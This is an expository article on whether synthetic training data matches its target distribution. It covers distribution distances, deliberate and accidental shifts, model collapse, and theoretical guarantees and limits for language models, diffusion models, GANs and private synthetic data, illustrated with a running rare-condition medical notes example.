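# Whether Synthetic Training Data Can Match Its Target Distribution, and What Happens When It Does Not

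## What it means for synthetic data to have the right distribution

Synthetic data are training examples, or labels for examples, that a model produces in place of a person or a measuring instrument. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed the idea in 1993 so that a census office could publish useful records without exposing anyone's answers. Machine-learning developers now often use synthetic data because they don't have enough real data. The Self-Instruct method, for example, starts with 175 human-written instructions and has a language model write 52,000 more for training models to follow instructions.

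A model trained on synthetic data, called the downstream model, learns the mix of cases the data contain. A generator may produce too many common cases and too few rare ones. Checking examples one at a time won't reveal this, since each may be flawless, so finding the problem requires comparing two distributions. The target distribution, P, gives the probability of each example in the setting where the downstream model will be used. The generator distribution, Q, gives the probability that a generative model produces each example when run with given prompts and sampling settings. Changing the prompts or settings therefore changes Q, even if the model stays the same.

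P can also differ from the distribution of the real data a developer has. For example, one hospital's records may be the only ones available for building a tool that another hospital, with different patients, will use. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two distributions for this reason.

### A rare condition in a set of medical notes

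Suppose that 1% of the notes doctors write in a health service concern a certain rare condition, and that a language model asked for the same kind of notes writes about it 0.2% of the time. The condition then comes up in about 100 of every 10,000 real notes and about 20 of every 10,000 synthetic ones. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that synthetic notes on the condition have the same distribution as real notes on it, and that the remaining synthetic notes have the same distribution as the remaining real ones.

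The support of a distribution is the set of examples to which it gives positive probability. The rare condition is in the support of both P and Q, so a developer who wants more notes on it can get them by drawing more samples. Drawing more samples cannot produce examples outside the support of Q. *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) describes 500 synthetic notes from Australian general practice, none of them about a patient under 18. For a doctor who also sees children, the support of P is wider than the support of Q, and drawing more notes the same way would not add any about children.

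The tail of a distribution consists of the examples it rarely produces. It has no exact cutoff, but most people would say it includes the condition in the example. Generators tend to make errors in the tail. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that, in a synthetic copy of a large cohort of diabetes patients, the relative error in a diagnosis's frequency rose substantially for diagnoses affecting fewer than 5% of patients.

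The density ratio, P(x)/Q(x), measures how common each example x is in the target distribution P relative to the synthetic distribution Q. For a note on the rare condition, the ratio is 0.01/0.002 = 5, so such notes are five times as common in the target. For any other note, it is 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992. Where P is positive and Q is zero, the ratio is infinite. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) sorts all cases by whether Q covers all of P, part of it, or none of it.

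### Three distances

A density ratio describes the mismatch for one example at a time, while a distance between distributions summarizes the whole mismatch in a single number. There are many such distances, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten. Three of them recur in work on synthetic data, and for the same pair of distributions, one can be small while another is large.

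The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

In the example, the event with the largest difference is "the note concerns the rare condition", so the distance is 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. Equivalently, real notes can be paired with synthetic ones so that only 0.8% of the pairs differ. The distance is very small on a scale from 0 to 1, even though four fifths of the notes on the condition are missing. If the generator had never produced the condition at all, the distance would still have been only 0.01.

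KL divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting data of one distribution with another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL(P‖Q) is about 0.0081 with natural logarithms. This averages a loss of log 5, or 1.61, on each note about the rare condition with a gain of 0.008 on each of the other notes, which partly offsets it. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0048. Under the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su set out, KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to something that P does not. If a generator drops the condition entirely, the total variation distance rises from 0.008 to 0.01, while KL(P‖Q) rises from 0.0081 to infinity.

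The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It depends on how the developer measures the distance between two notes. If every note on the condition is at distance 1 from every other note, the answer is again 0.008, because 0.8% of the probability must move a distance of 1. If the developer counts changed words instead, and a note on the condition differs from an ordinary one by a short phrase, the figure shrinks. Odunlami and colleagues stress that the Wasserstein distance can be arbitrarily small even between distributions whose supports do not overlap. For example, if every synthetic note ends with a stray space and no real note does, the two sets have no notes in common and the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is one keystroke.

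### What "right" can mean

In the strictest sense, Q should equal P as a joint distribution, so that every combination of features in the notes appears in the right proportion. For labeled examples, this requires both the right mix of cases and the right answer given the case. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), on language models that stand in for survey respondents, uses the standard names for the two failures, covariate shift and concept shift. A set of notes has covariate shift if it includes too few cases of the rare condition, and concept shift if it includes the right number but gives a fifth of them the wrong diagnosis.

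Many developers require only that Q agree with P on a list of statistics. Songsiritat weighted the choice of conditions by a national survey of what patients bring to Australian doctors, and most categories came out within one or two percentage points of the survey. This check is useful but limited. Depression accounts for 1.3% of presentations in the survey and 2.6% of the synthetic notes, a small gap in percentage points but a doubling in frequency. Statistics outside the list may also disagree even when those on it match. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) presents a model that generates patient records. HIV occurs in 0.8% of the real patients and 0.7% of the synthetic ones, so a table of diagnoses would show close agreement. Among patients with HIV, however, the share on the drug ritonavir falls from 19.2% in the real data to 10.8% in the synthetic data. Multiplying the two ratios gives a density ratio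 of about 2 for an HIV patient on ritonavir. To catch such mismatches, *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) compares synthetic survey answers with real ones at three levels: each variable alone, pairs of variables, and all variables jointly.

An even weaker requirement is that every example be valid, meaning a note that a doctor could have written about a patient who could exist. Ten thousand flawless notes about influenza would meet it. Requiring variety as well would rule out that extreme, but *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that plausible and diverse records may still get the population's proportions wrong. This matters because practitioners ask for something close to validity and variety. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI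 Development Pipeline* (2025), they most commonly wanted synthetic data to be diverse and to resemble natural data. A set of notes with the rare condition at 0.2% could satisfy both.

Another view is that the right data are those that train the best model, whether or not they resemble the target distribution. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) calls this utility, as distinct from fidelity, and notes that the same data may have very different utility for different tasks. Even in principle, the data with the highest fidelity may not have the highest utility. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) constructs problems that an efficient learner can solve when trained on some other distribution but not when trained on the test distribution. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, with a procedure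 that rewards the effect its examples have on the downstream model and does nothing to bring Q closer to P.

### Departing from the target on purpose

A gap between Q and P may therefore be exactly what the developer wanted. The most common case is class balancing. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) describes this as choosing a class, with every class equally likely, and then drawing an example from that class. If the medical notes are divided into those that concern the rare condition and those that don't, half the resulting set concerns the condition. The total variation distance between this set and P is 0.49, about sixty times that of the set in which only 0.2% of notes concern the condition. A developer who judged the two sets only by their distance from P would reject the balanced one and keep the one that underrepresents the condition.

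Such choices are common in medical work. *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025), on software that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, adds 50 synthetic notes for each code with no real examples and progressively fewer for codes with more real examples. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), real case reports covered 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding synthetic reports raised coverage to 32.84%. Fairness can be another reason. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe loan records in which past discrimination is part of P, so the developer looks for the distribution closest to the learned one that also meets a fairness condition.

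In each of these cases the developer has replaced P with another target, and drift should be measured against that target. If the plan was half and half, a set that comes out at 40% has drifted by 0.1, whatever its distance from the real world. A set that comes out at 0.2% has also drifted if nobody chose that figure. Songsiritat explains the largest gap in the notes. The survey's catch-all category "Other" makes up 40.4% of real presentations but 28.1% of synthetic ones, and the paper states that the shift is deliberate, in favour of conditions that trainee doctors have to know. Without that statement, an outsider could not tell whether the shift was intended or an error.

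### Where an unplanned departure enters

Suppose nobody wanted the 0.2%. It could have come from any of several places, and the final figure alone does not tell which.

Because the real sample is finite, it can underrepresent rare cases or miss them entirely. A sample of 500 real notes should contain about five with the condition, but roughly 4% of such samples would contain one or none. A generator that faithfully copied one of those samples would write about the condition at most 0.2% of the time. An event with probability 1 in 10,000 is absent from a sample of 10,000 about 37% of the time. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes data in which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−β), a pattern typical of word frequencies. A sample of T examples then includes items down to about rank T^(1/β), so with β = 2, a hundred times more data reaches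 only ten times further down the ranking.

Training adds errors that more data would not fix. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the model cannot represent the distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks assigns too much probability to the values between them. In the second, the model could represent the distribution, but the learning procedure or the choice of objective leads it to learn a different one.

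Sampling settings then alter the output of even a perfect model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Temperature, written τ, raises every probability on the list to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Suppose one token determined whether a note concerns the rare condition, with a 1% chance that it does. A temperature of 0.74 would by itself reduce that chance to 0.2%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a similar temperature, 0.7, to generate its text. Truncation removes unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.95, top-p sampling would keep only the 99%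 option, which removes the rare condition from the support of Q.

The prompt determines which part of the model's range the developer samples, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* examined 36,000 patient vignettes on 18 medical conditions, generated by two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For every condition, the racial mix of the invented patients differed significantly from published US statistics. A developer can set some of these features directly, as Songsiritat did by fixing the condition, the type of clinic and the doctor's writing style for each note. This controls the proportions of those features, but the wording within each note still comes from the model.

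The last step is filtering. The pipeline in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* discards documents that are far too short or too long, and Songsiritat had a language model flag notes with medical errors before reviewing them by hand. Both steps are sensible, but notes on a rare condition may well be longer than most, or unusual enough for a screening model to flag. If a filter removed four in five of those notes and nothing else, their share of the data would again fall from 1% to 0.2%.

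### When output becomes training data

So far the data have flowed one way, from the real world through a generator to a downstream model. They flow in a loop if the downstream model is itself a generator and its output goes into the next training set. This can happen by design, or because people publish generated text and developers collect it from the web. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes each round's training data as a mixture, with a share 1 − λ from the human distribution and a share λ from the current model. The larger λ is, the more the next model learns the current model's departures from the human distribution as though they were facts about the world. This can lead to the deterioration that Shumailov and colleagues call model collapse.

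A generation is one round of training a model and sampling new data from it. Experiments on the loop mostly follow one of two schemes, replace or accumulate. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Under replace, each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Under accumulate, developers add the new output to the earlier data, including the original real data. In the medical example, with sets of equal size, the rare condition would make up 0.2% of the second model's training notes under replace and 0.6% under accumulate. If the condition's share then fell by four fifths, as it did with the first model, 0.04% of the second model's own notes would concern the condition under replace and 0.12% under accumulate.

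## What each kind of generator guarantees about its output

The main kinds of generator are language models, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks. For each, there are theorems that bound the distance between the generator distribution Q and the target P. Almost all of them show that Q is close to P if some measure of training error is small, so how useful the guarantee is depends on whether anyone can measure that error. The theorems also assume that P is the distribution that produced the training data. If those data differ from the setting where the generator's output will be used, even a generator that learns P perfectly will reproduce that difference.

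### Language models

Because a language model writes token by token, the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers train such a model to reduce its log-loss, the average of −log Q(x) over real documents x. The loss is the sum of two quantities:

log-loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P), the entropy of P, is the loss that would remain even if Q equalled P, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Only KL(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between P and Q. A developer who measures a loss of 2.30 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) can't tell how much of it comes from each term, because nobody knows the entropy of clinical notes.

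A developer can use the loss to rank models by how close they are to P. When two models are compared on the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference in loss equals the difference in KL divergence (Cao and Vempala, 2025, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*). A fall in loss from 2.31 to 2.30 nats per token brings the model 10 nats closer to P on a 1,000-token document, but the remaining divergence is unknown.

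Suppose somebody did know the entropy, and the excess loss was only 0.01 nats per token. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between whole documents is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 1,000 tokens give 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality, the usual route from KL divergence to total variation distance, then gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2) = √5 ≈ 2.24

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's bound is uninformative here. A sharper inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives 0.99998, which is barely more useful. For Pinsker's bound to fall to 0.1, the excess would have to be 0.02 nats per document, or 0.00002 nats per token.

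An important fault can also produce only a tiny excess. The generator that neglects the rare condition has a KL divergence of only 0.0081 nats per note. In notes of 1,000 tokens, that is about eight millionths of a nat per token, which no developer would notice in a training curve.

Cao and Vempala get a stronger bound by considering only tests that take the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, and return yes or no. For example, a test might check whether the k tokens contain a grammatical error. Averaged over positions in a document of n tokens, the rates of "yes" for the model's continuations and the real ones differ by at most √(k·KL/(2n)). With a KL divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.22 for windows of 10 tokens and reaches 1 for windows of 200.

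Their main theorem does not require knowing the KL divergence. If a test could tell the model's continuations from real ones with an advantage of α, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags would reduce the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, where k is the window length in tokens. So if a slightly larger model can't reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists within the class the theorem covers. For recurrent neural networks (an older design than the transformers used in today's language models), training two sizes and comparing their losses is enough, with probability at least 0.9. For an advantage of 0.1 and windows of 10 tokens, the threshold for the loss reduction is 0.00025 nats per token.

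A developer could make that comparison, but the theorem requires each network to have the lowest possible loss for its size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The bound on the model's running time also grows faster than exponentially in k. Every window in the theorem follows the beginning of a real document, whereas most of a synthetic document follows text that the model wrote.

The log-loss describes the model at temperature 1, so a developer who samples at 0.7 is using a different Q. Developers also tend to generate data with chat models, which are trained further after learning to predict text. This later training does not minimize log-loss on real documents, so even comparing models by log-loss is no longer meaningful.

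Some documents are hard to write from left to right but easy to produce in another order. Cao and Vempala give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce such documents easily by picking the primes first and then multiplying them. A model that has to write the product first must then factor it, and it will fail once the product is large enough. A developer who wants synthetic problems with correct solutions may therefore do better to generate the solution first.

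### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image or other example by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train it, developers add Gaussian noise to real examples until almost nothing else is left. At each noise level, the network learns the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. The score points towards more probable examples.

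Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved that good scores lead to good samples. Up to a constant factor, their bound is

TV(P, Q) ≤ √KL(P‖γ) · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)·√T + ε√T

Here γ is the standard Gaussian distribution, T is how long the noising process runs, h is the step size, and d is the number of coordinates in an example (for an image, the number of pixel values). L is the upper limit on how sharply the score changes from place to place, m is the typical size of an example, and ε² is the mean squared error of the learned score.

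The initialisation error, √KL(P‖γ)·e^(−T), arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, whereas real examples noised for time T still retain a little of the original data. It shrinks exponentially as T grows. The discretisation error, which depends on the step size h, arises because the sampler holds the score fixed during each step, so smaller steps reduce it. The score error, ε√T, comes from training. More computation during sampling does not reduce it, and a larger T increases it slightly.

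The only conditions on P are that L, m and KL(P‖γ) are finite. The data may therefore form many separate clusters, a case that earlier theorems either excluded or covered only with bounds that grew exponentially. If the examples lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, KL(P‖γ) is infinite, and the total variation distance is 1 whatever the developer does, because the sampler's output spreads over the whole space. For this case, Chen and colleagues stop the sampler slightly early and prove that its output is close to P in Wasserstein distance, assuming only that the data are bounded.

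Later work has mostly tried to reduce the discretisation error. *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (2024) shows that this error shrinks in proportion to d divided by the number of steps, where earlier results had the square root of that ratio. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many steps instead of four times as many. In *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling*, Xun and Price (2026) bound how far such improvements can go in the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d evaluations of the score are enough for a total variation distance of 0.01, and at least about √d are necessary even for a distance below 0.99. Their hard case is a mixture of clusters whose number the sampler doesn't know. The sampler can locate the clusters only within a narrow band of noise levels, and it must search many levels to find that band because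 the band depends on the number of clusters.

For an image with a million values, √d is 1,000, yet samplers in use often produce good-looking images in a few steps. Real images may be much easier than the worst case. The samples may also look excellent but occur in the wrong proportions. The theorems don't show which of these is true for a given model.

The remaining score error could do the most harm to proportions. Suppose a diffusion model generates X-rays and 1% of real ones show a rare condition. With T = 10 and constants ignored, the score term is below 0.008, the error in the running example, only if ε is below about 0.0025. Its √T factor comes from a proof that compares the sampler's whole path from noise to image with the ideal path, although early errors may fade before the end. *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues,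 2026) bounds the error in the final samples directly, separately for each statistic of the data. When P is a mixture of well-separated clusters, most of the accumulated error does not affect a statistic with the same average in every cluster, such as the overall sharpness of the X-rays, but it can affect the share of images in each cluster.

Giapitzakis and colleagues point to evidence that diffusion models skew the balance between classes of image while the individual images look right. They also construct pairs of distributions that differ by more than the score error, even though a single estimated score is equally accurate for both. No sampling method could then recover the right distribution from the score alone.

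The guarantee therefore depends on the score error ε, which a user can't determine from the training loss. Developers train the network to predict the noise they added, and at each noise level the loss equals the squared score error plus a constant that depends on P. The constant is unknown, as the entropy was for language models. Theory doesn't give a value for ε either. Chen and colleagues considered guarantees for training the score network out of reach, because they would require an understanding of how neural networks learn. *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds total variation in terms of the number of training examples, but for shallow networks and with a rate that depends on the dimension. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) takes a small score error as given, on the grounds that the assumptions behind results of this kind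 are difficult to justify for the deep networks in use.

The guarantee also depends on the sampler. Some developers prefer deterministic samplers, which add no new noise during sampling. *A Sharp Convergence Theory for The Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives an example in which the learned score's mean squared error becomes arbitrarily small but the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target doesn't improve. A guarantee for such a sampler therefore needs a further assumption about the learned score.

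### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If no discriminator, however large, can tell them apart, the generator has learned P, because the Wasserstein distance equals the largest gap between the averages of f over P and over Q, where f ranges over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. But approximating every such function can take exponentially large networks, and real discriminators are much smaller, so their failure to tell the examples apart doesn't guarantee that the generator has learned P.

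Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, show that the gap is probably serious, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits, and it is local if each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. A generator that stretches 100 bits to 200 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, a tiny fraction, yet no efficient program can distinguish its output from random strings.

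Chen, Li and colleagues build this function into a neural network with a fixed number of layers. For a broad family of targets, the resulting generator's distribution is a constant Wasserstein distance from P, but no discriminator of polynomial size, depth and steepness can separate the two. More training data wouldn't help, because the result concerns the exact averages over P and Q. The result holds even when another network of the same modest kind could represent P perfectly. They also built such a generator from a well-known candidate function, and a discriminator trained against it by standard methods failed to distinguish its output from the target.

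They designed this generator to deceive, and ordinary training may never produce one like it. Training and scoring a downstream model is also an efficient computation, so a difference that no efficient test can find may do that model little harm. The more practical worry is that a real GAN has learned to fool only one discriminator, the one its developer trained. A user can't prove that it would fool others either. Chen, Li and colleagues show that a proof, without unproven assumptions, that a generator of this type fools even a quite restricted class of discriminators would settle decades-old open questions about the power of circuits.

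### Limits on any learner

Some obstacles come from the data and apply to any generator. A classical result in statistics is that if all we know about a density on d coordinates is that it is smooth, with s derivatives, the best possible total variation error from n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(2s+d)). With two derivatives and one coordinate, halving the error takes about six times as much data. With two derivatives and 100 coordinates, it takes 2^52 times as much, or about 4.5 million billion. Images and text have far more than 100 coordinates, so if generators do learn them well, the data must have a great deal of structure that smoothness doesn't capture. Nobody has described that structure precisely enough to derive a guarantee from it.

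One thing about the unseen part of P can be measured, and easily. The missing mass is the probability that the next real example will be one that the training data lack. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the fraction of training examples that occur exactly once. Suppose a developer lists the combination of diagnosis, drug and complication in each of 10,000 notes, and 1,500 of the combinations occur once. Then about 15% of future notes should have a combination that isn't in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate, which holds for any distribution as long as the examples are independent draws from it. With N examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

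1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/δ)/N)

At 95% confidence this is 5 percentage points for 10,000 notes and half a point for a million.

A generator then faces a choice about that 15%. If it only repeats combinations from the training data, it gives zero probability to 15% of P, so the total variation distance is at least 0.15 and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. If it writes new combinations, some may be impossible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this choice into a theorem about arbitrary facts, those that no rule could predict, such as who ate which sandwich where. They call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. A calibrated model must give roughly the missing mass to statements outside its training data. Among those, falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the training data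 don't show which are which, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In its simplest form, with n training documents and at least 99% probability, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that occurs only once, a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half of what it writes about lunches. There is no statistical reason for errors on facts that occur more than once, such as references to well-known books.

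The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document holds at most one fact, and that nobody gives the model a prompt. Kalai and Vempala argue that prompts could well make hallucination worse. The most important assumption is that every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true. This fits lunches and street addresses better than medicine, where general knowledge rules out many combinations that no note mentions. A generator of clinical notes may therefore make far fewer errors about drugs and complications than the bound suggests, but no fewer in the names and dates it makes up.

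A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) did this deliberately by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell. In synthetic data, this thins the tail, because the extra probability given to familiar facts has to come from the rest. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the same assumption about unseen facts, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not. Their result also shows that more data alone can't eliminate false statements once a model produces new ones. One of the original bounds had left that possibility open because it became vacuous as the training data grew.

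### Validity against breadth

A separate line of theory studies what a generator could learn from examples in the best case, without using probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary picks a target language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one by one in any order, and after each one the generator must produce a new string that the adversary hasn't shown. The generator gets no feedback on its answers, and it succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the target language.

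Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it is usually impossible to learn which language is the target in this setting. Suppose the examples are integers instead of strings, and the candidates are "all integers" and, for every number s, "all integers from −s upward". If the lowest number so far is −3, the target may be all the integers from −3 upward, or the adversary may not have reached −4 yet. Finitely many examples are never enough to tell which. Generating is still easy, because a number larger than any seen so far is correct whichever candidate is the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds at generation for every countable list of candidates.

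However, the easy strategy never produces a negative number, and their general algorithm has a similar weakness because its output may come from smaller and smaller parts of the target. This loss of variety is called mode collapse. The 500 Australian notes pose the same problem because they include no patient under 18. A generator trained on them cannot determine whether children are outside the target or just missing from the sample.

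In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that when the candidate targets can't be told apart from examples alone, no generator that writes token by token can eventually produce every unseen string of the target and nothing else. The result holds even when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. It also holds when the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, at least for generators that eventually settle on a fixed output set. If P is the target distribution and Q is the generator's, omitting valid strings makes the KL divergence KL(P‖Q) infinite, and producing invalid ones makes KL(Q‖P) infinite.

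A generator can be guaranteed to cover part of its target. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure coverage by listing the target's strings in a fixed order and finding what fraction of the early ones the generator eventually produces. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), their first algorithm guaranteed at least 1/8, and later work raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible. The limit is 1/2 largely because the generator gets no credit for strings the adversary has already revealed, and an adversary who takes turns with it can reveal about half of the target's strings first, even if the generator knows the target from the start.

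A generator can cover its target well overall and still leave a region nearly empty. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists of candidate targets, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large stretches of the target with almost no output. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) determine the exact best possible local coverage when the strings lie along a line, and for any value between 0 and 1/2 they construct a case in which that value is the best. When each string is a point in two or more dimensions, as in the vectors that language models use to represent text, a single generator may be unable to achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate, so its designer has to decide which candidates matter most.

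Requiring the output to represent listed groups in the same proportions as the training data comes closer to what the medical developer wants. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) shows that this is achievable in the limit under certain conditions, even for infinitely many groups. It also shows that no algorithm can do this if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, although such checks are enough for plain generation.

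As guarantees for a user, all these positive results share a weakness. The generator is right "from some point on", with no signal that the point has come. Only for a finite list of candidates do Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which every output is valid. (The game also assumes that the adversary shows only real strings; a generator whose own output enters the stream belongs with the theory of retraining.)

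### Guarantees that users can have

Kalavasis and colleagues show that full coverage without errors becomes possible for every countable list of candidates if the generator also sees examples of strings outside the target. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) study a practical form of such feedback, in which the learner can ask whether a given example is valid. A doctor could check medical notes this way, and a compiler could check code. The paper gives the example of a corpus made up partly of poems by four-year-olds and partly of articles from a leading mathematics journal. Without feedback, a model may never learn that the articles it generates have invalid proofs despite having the right style.

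Hanneke and colleagues require a generator to produce almost no invalid output and to have nearly as good coverage as the best fully valid model in a chosen family. Finding such a generator can take exponentially many questions in the number of features if it must come from that family, but a polynomial number is enough if it may come from outside. The result is easy to check, because users can measure coverage on fresh real examples, and reviewing a few hundred outputs can show that no more than about 1% of output is invalid.

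A developer can also settle for a model that matches its target on a fixed class of tests. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) gives algorithms that learn a model of something too large to read in full, such as a social network, from random samples of it. Each test in the class accepts the model and the real object at rates that differ by at most a set amount. The algorithms need an efficient way to find a test in the class on which the current model does badly, so that they can correct the model. No class of small tests can check some properties, such as the exact number of people in a population who have a condition, but Hu and colleagues show how to build some of these into the model as requirements.

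In query matching, the developer lists test questions, such as "what share of patients are over 65 and take ritonavir?", and the synthetic records must give nearly the same answers as the real ones. Anyone who has the real data can check this directly. But if every answer may be wrong by one percentage point, a condition that affects 1% of patients can disappear from the records without breaking the guarantee, so rare groups need their own, tighter tolerances.

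Query matching is most useful for confidential records, the purpose of Rubin's original proposal. The usual formal standard of confidentiality, differential privacy, requires that changing one person's record change the probability of any published result by at most a small factor, plus a tiny allowance in some versions. Moritz Hardt, Katrina Ligett and Frank McSherry published a simple method in 2012. It starts with equal weight on every possible record. In each round it uses a randomised rule to pick a question for which the current weights give a poor answer, adds noise to the true answer, and shifts the weights towards that noisy answer. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the list of questions can be very long. However, the method needs a weight for every possible record, and records with 50 yes-or-no entries have 2^50 possible values, about a million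 billion.

Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved in 2011 that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient differentially private algorithm can always produce synthetic records that approximately preserve the joint frequencies of every pair of attributes. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them. Publishing the pair frequencies as a table with added noise is quick, since 50 attributes form only 1,225 pairs, but finding a set of records that fits the table is hard.

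The proof uses a database of messages that carry valid digital signatures. Synthetic records that preserve the share of valid signatures must themselves contain some. An efficient algorithm can't forge a signature, so it has to copy a real record, and that breaks privacy. Ullman and Vadhan encode the signatures so that the same argument holds even if the synthetic data preserves only the frequencies of pairs of attribute values.

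The theorem's hard case is a database of signed messages, so efficient methods may still work well on ordinary data such as hospital records. Developers therefore use heuristics to fit synthetic records to the noisy answers. The algorithm uses the real data only to choose questions and measure answers, so a poor fit makes the synthetic records less accurate but doesn't weaken privacy.

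## Asking a language model for a stated distribution

The simplest way to control the proportions of synthetic data is to state them in the prompt. A developer who wants 1% of medical notes to concern a rare condition can include that percentage in a prompt for a single note, then send the prompt 10,000 times. Developers use the same method to request balanced answer positions in exam questions or census proportions in descriptions of people. It works only if the model can produce each kind of output with the probability stated in the prompt.

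If a prompt asks a model to answer "Heads" 0.5% of the time, the answers have the right distribution only if the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.005. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) made this request of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Matching a stated distribution is harder for medical notes than for coin flips, because the choice of condition may depend on many tokens.

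Models are much better at stating a distribution than at sampling from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for one outcome per call, telling it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52, compared with 0.03 when a single call asked for the probabilities. The prompt in these tasks contained the probabilities, which made them easy to state, but the gap remains when the prompt doesn't contain them. On 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the model's one-call estimate of the public's answers was a distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it answered as 100 different respondents, one per call, the distance was 0.46.

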